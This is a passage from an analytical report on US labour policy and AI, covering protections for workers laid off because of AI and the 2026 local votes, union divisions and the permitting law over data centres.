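The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with 100 or more full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. But a layoff of fewer than 500 people counts only if it affects at least 50 people and at least a third of those at the site. Sixty agents are 30% of the workforce, so the company can dismiss them without notice. If it had laid off 70, or 35%, it would have had to warn them by mid-October. California requires notice for a layoff of 50 or more, whatever the percentage.

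No federal law entitles the agent to severance pay. Unemployment insurance is available whether or not AI caused the job loss, but each state sets its own amounts. Many pay about half of previous wages, up to a limit, for as long as 26 weeks. For this agent, that would be $400 a week, or $10,400 over 26 weeks. Florida has long paid no more than $275 a week, usually for 12 weeks, or $3,300 in total.

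The agent can seek training through a local job center, which receives federal money to help people find work and can sometimes pay for a course. The agent has no right to a course, however, and the money may run out. Resolution 7 also demands the revival of Trade Adjustment Assistance, but that would help the agent only if Congress expanded the program to cover people who lose their jobs to software.

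| | Notice | Income | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law now | None, or 60 days if 70 agents go | About $400 a week in many states | A course if the job center can pay |
| Warner-Hawley bill | No change | No change | No change |
| Kelly bill | No reported change | At least $600 a week for 26 weeks | Grants for paid service jobs |
| California from January 2027 | 60 days, with information about AI's role | No change | No change |
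| AFL-CIO principles | "Proper" | "Meaningful" | "Effective" |

If the Warner-Hawley bill were already in force, the company would report the agent's layoff by 30 January 2027, and the Department of Labor would include it in a total published by 1 March, two and a half months after the agent lost the job.

Kelly's bill would pay the agent $15,600 over 26 weeks, $5,200 more than the agent would get in a state that replaces half of wages and nearly five times as much as in Florida. It would not restore the job or guarantee a comparable one. If the agent had still not found work by the middle of June 2027, the benefits would run out, and the agent would have to rely on savings, family or any other state help.

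## Votes against data centers, with unions on both sides

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. They voted against the industry on 40 of them. Mills Rodrigo noted that local resistance to data centers has been the most visible American opposition to AI. But residents mostly objected to the noise and the effects on water and electricity, and some of the AFL-CIO's largest unions campaigned on the industry's side.

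### The November measures

The table groups the results that Bonatesta reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

| Outcome | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 |
| Approved another limit, such as a public vote on each project | 5 |
| Opposed data centers in a non-binding vote | 9 |
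| Refused a rezoning or other permission | 6 |
| Rejected a limit (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The results cover fewer than 41 communities because some voted more than once. Wilmington, Ohio, for instance, rejected four rezonings. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the 40 out of 41 result overstates opposition in a typical town.

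Voters in Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, approved Issue 28, which requires residents' approval for any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Twenty megawatts is roughly what 16,000 average American homes use. The measure also sets enforceable standards for a development's impact on the community.

A data center that exceeds any one of the limits requires a vote, so one drawing 60 megawatts on 30 acres would need one. None of the limits concerns employment, so a small data center would not need a vote even if it ran software that replaced thousands of clerks.

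General Motors stopped making cars in Janesville, Wisconsin, in 2008, so the city had more reason than most to welcome a big employer. Its voters still decided that any development costing more than $450 million on the old factory site, where a data center has been proposed, must go to a public vote.

### Bills, water and jobs

Voters told reporters they worried about the sites' water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on local utilities, Trapnell reported. Trapnell mentions jobs only as a benefit, alongside investment and property taxes. *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) adds pollution and heat to the complaints. Neither account mentions a fear that AI will put people out of work.

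The worry about electricity is well founded. Data centers used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy expected their share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). If utilities have to build power lines and plants for data centers, other customers may pay part of the cost.

Polls show opposition well beyond the towns that voted. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Gallup also found that about seven in ten oppose local construction. In a September Pew Research Center survey, about three in five said they would not want a new data center in their community.

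These totals do not separate people who fear losing their jobs from people who fear higher electricity bills. The questions probably reflect the second fear better, because they concern a nearby site. Someone worried about being replaced by a chatbot has little reason to object more to a data center nearby than to one 500 miles away, since the chatbot can run in either.

In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, which suggests that the hostility extends beyond people's own neighborhoods. But a general ban would also appeal to someone worried only about electricity prices, because data centers can raise them across a whole region.

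Opposition rose by 29 points in Heatmap's polling while companies were blaming AI for far more layoffs than before. Over the same period, disputes about data centers broke out in hundreds of towns, and electricity bills in many states were rising faster than wages, according to the AFL-CIO's *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow*, the full text of Resolution 7. The timing therefore does not settle what caused the rise. Fear for jobs may well have added to the opposition, but there is much better evidence for the local complaints.

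### What the building trades gain

Construction workers depend on a steady supply of new projects, and data centers are among the few kinds of building that are growing. Mills Rodrigo reported that companies spent a record $6.5 billion on them in July 2026, and that data centers accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier.

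Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) gives a lower Census Bureau figure for April of $50 billion (presumably an annual rate), or 2.3% of all construction spending. Even at July's pace of $78 billion a year, data centers would make up less than 4% of American construction.

For some local unions, however, data centers are the main source of work. Dorsey Hager, a union official in Columbus, estimated that they provide at least 40% of the hours that building trades members work in central Ohio (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). Grove City's new veto therefore applies in an area where union members depend heavily on data center work. For the electricians of Local 26, around Washington, D.C., the share is at least 50%. Data centers also need power plants, and a boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania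 was assembling a class of more than 200 apprentices after recruiting none for four years.

How much of the work nationally goes to union members is less clear. The plumbers' union says its members work on more than 90% of American data center projects, but a project counts toward that figure even if most of its workers are nonunion. A survey by a contractors' association suggests that union members do about a third of the work, much the same as in other commercial construction.

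The unions have secured some of this work through agreements. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions with more than 3 million members, announced its training partnership with OpenAI in March. In April it announced a labor agreement for a Michigan data center campus, part of a building program called Stargate that involves OpenAI and the software company Oracle. Unions have also negotiated an agreement for Project Blue, a campus in Arizona. Construction project agreements usually set pay and hiring rules for the whole site and forbid strikes until the work is finished.

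In return, the companies get allies who are more popular than they are. Union members have filled seats at council meetings from Missouri to Pennsylvania, and were sometimes the only people to speak in favor of a project. In Joliet, Illinois, one resident complained that union members had "bullied a lot of people" on their way into the meeting. Unions also lobbied against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and against ending Virginia's tax exemption for data centers.

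In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, Shuler's home union, sent its members a memo telling them to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction. The union wrote that bans would "eliminate critical opportunities for union workers" and asked for strong labor standards instead.

Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' union, defended the alliance by saying that if his union refused to take part, "the data centers would still be getting built". He is probably right that refusing the work wouldn't stop them, because nonunion contractors could do much of it. But his argument is weaker as a defense of lobbying, because political pressure can stop construction and the unions are helping to resist that pressure. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, though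 some of the delayed ones may still go ahead.

### Unions that object

In August, Don Slaiman, political coordinator of the electricians' Local 26, argued in a New York Times op-ed that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in The Guardian in September that unions should unite against data center construction because of the technology it makes possible, as Mills Rodrigo recounts.

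Slaiman is right that data centers do much more than run AI, but most of the services on his list worked before the current boom. The two men disagree about the additional buildings, and demand for those comes largely from AI. Electricians earn wages from each one, but Turner's members do office work, much of which AI can already assist with or do.

Turner's remedy would protect those members only if it worked nationally. Farm laborers who broke a threshing machine in 1830 could bring back some winter work in their own village, because the grain had to be threshed there. An office worker gets no such benefit if a town bans a data center and the company builds it in the next state. A national moratorium could slow AI by making computing scarcer and more expensive, but companies could still use existing data centers or build abroad.

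Few unions have gone as far as Turner. About half a dozen union leaders stood with Senator Bernie Sanders in April when he called for a moratorium until Congress passed protections for workers. Bloomberg Law reported that only two of them, from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions, explicitly supported slowing construction, and that only the nurses had formally endorsed his legislation. Jamie Brown, co-president of the nurses' union, accused hospital executives of using AI to justify unsafe staffing levels and to replace nurses' judgment. The American Federation of Teachers did not support a moratorium, although its affiliate for university professors did.

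AFSCME, the main union of state and local government employees, took a position between the two camps. *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution from the union's August convention, says governments should not subsidize data centers and residents should have a say in whether to allow them. Developers would have to report their expected water and power use before building. The resolution tells AFSCME's affiliates to "consider supporting" state and local moratoriums, which would give officials time to study the effects.

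The resolution names AI as a major cause of the boom but does not mention job losses from AI. Its objections are to water use, electricity costs, pollution, noise and lost tax revenue. Lost tax revenue directly affects AFSCME's members, since taxes pay their wages. Like the building trades, the union wants prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships on data center projects, so the two sides could agree on labor standards even where they disagree about whether to build.

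### The compromise in Resolution 7

The AFL-CIO had to write a policy that all these unions could accept. Its June resolution neither supports nor opposes a moratorium. It demands that data centers be "built, operated, secured and maintained in the United States with union labor", which gives the building trades what they most want. It also says that data centers should conserve energy and water and pay "their fair share" of the costs, which addresses residents' complaints. Each state would decide whether data centers pay a fair share of taxes.

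The compromise depends on treating data centers and AI as separate subjects, so a delegate could vote both to restrain AI and to build the facilities it runs on. The resolution's section on AI attacks "Big Tech billionaires" and warns of threatened jobs. The section on data centers comes several pages later and never mentions AI. It describes data centers as the foundation of the internet and the digital economy, and says that they and their suppliers already employ tens of thousands of union members.

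In April Shuler said the debate over data centers presented "a false choice" between workers and communities. That is a reasonable answer to complaints about water and electricity, because a developer can pay for a new power line or use less water. It does not answer Turner, who objects to the effects of a data center that works as intended. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said the resolution fell short and that all the unions needed to meet and discuss how AI was affecting their industries.

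State leaders have mostly accepted the compromise. Axios reported that Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, who had called for action on AI, opposed a moratorium and said hospitals and universities would need the data centers too.

### A new law on permits

In December Congress made it easier to build the power lines that data centers need. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews and permits for infrastructure, including power lines, pipelines and nuclear plants. It also makes projects harder to challenge in court. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, warned that it would cut the time people have to sue from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026).

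The law also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they require. The office of Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico and one of the bill's four main sponsors, said data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy. If all the extra money went to reducing household bills, each of the country's roughly 130 million households would save about $27 a year.

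The Senate passed the bill by 62 to 33 on 19 November, with 15 Democrats in favor. In the House, 46 Democrats defied their leaders to support it (Chastain, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Reform Bill With 46 Democrats Joining Republicans*). President Trump signed it on 3 December (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*). His administration claims the law will unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

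Unions and clean energy companies supported the permitting bill, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*. Three months before the senators introduced the bill, Resolution 7 had called for permitting reform with "good, union jobs" and faster projects. But labor was again divided, as the coalition against the bill included labor organizations, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026).

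The opponents concentrated on data centers, which were much less popular than power lines or public transit. Heatmap, citing a leaked transcript, reported that they had planned this message within hours of the bill's release. The AI Now Institute called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and said it would override the few powers that state and local authorities had over technology companies. Some supporters claimed that the bill would not help data centers at all. Heatmap found that both sides were exaggerating.

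The claim about local powers matters more, because losing those powers would undo the November votes. The law weakens some state powers, including the ability to challenge projects over water quality. But Liu and colleagues reported that most data centers stand on private land and need permission from state and local authorities, and those authorities keep control over zoning. A town's ban should therefore survive, although the law may make it easier to connect a data center somewhere else.

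On 30 November, before the House vote, protesters gathered at Jeffries' office in Brooklyn to urge him to stop the bill. Police arrested 23 people, according to CBS News' *23 arrested at protest outside Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' Brooklyn office*. The organizers' press release, *23 Arrested in Somber Civil Disobedience Urging Hakeem Jeffries to Stop BAAJA*, called the bill "the Data Center Development Bill".

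### How close this is to Shuler's revolt

The campaign against data centers differs from the revolution Shuler described at Davos, which was about workers left jobless when employers replaced them with AI. The people voting in Grove City and Janesville were residents deciding what companies could build nearby, and most of them presumably had not lost their jobs. The arrests in Brooklyn were over a law on permits.

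The labor movement as a whole has not led the opposition to AI, Mills Rodrigo concluded, though some unions have begun organizing against it in their own workplaces. Hollywood's unions struck partly over AI in 2023, but their members were trying to protect jobs they still had. Strikes and protests over lost jobs may draw less attention than a fight over a data center, so the lack of prominent ones does not show that nobody has protested.

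The votes fit better with the milder reading of "revolution", in which voters turn against politicians who side with the industry. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won his Senate race after making data centers central to his campaign and calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing or restricting construction. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that month, gaining at least 262 state legislative seats, so it would be a mistake to credit the issue with any particular victory.

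If AI begins to displace many more people, much of the public will already distrust the industry and have experience voting against it. Unions would have difficulty leading a movement against the industry. Mills Rodrigo argues that they cannot use the public's anger unless they settle their differences or defy some of their most powerful members. Those members include the electricians, whose union trained Shuler and now needs the data centers for work.
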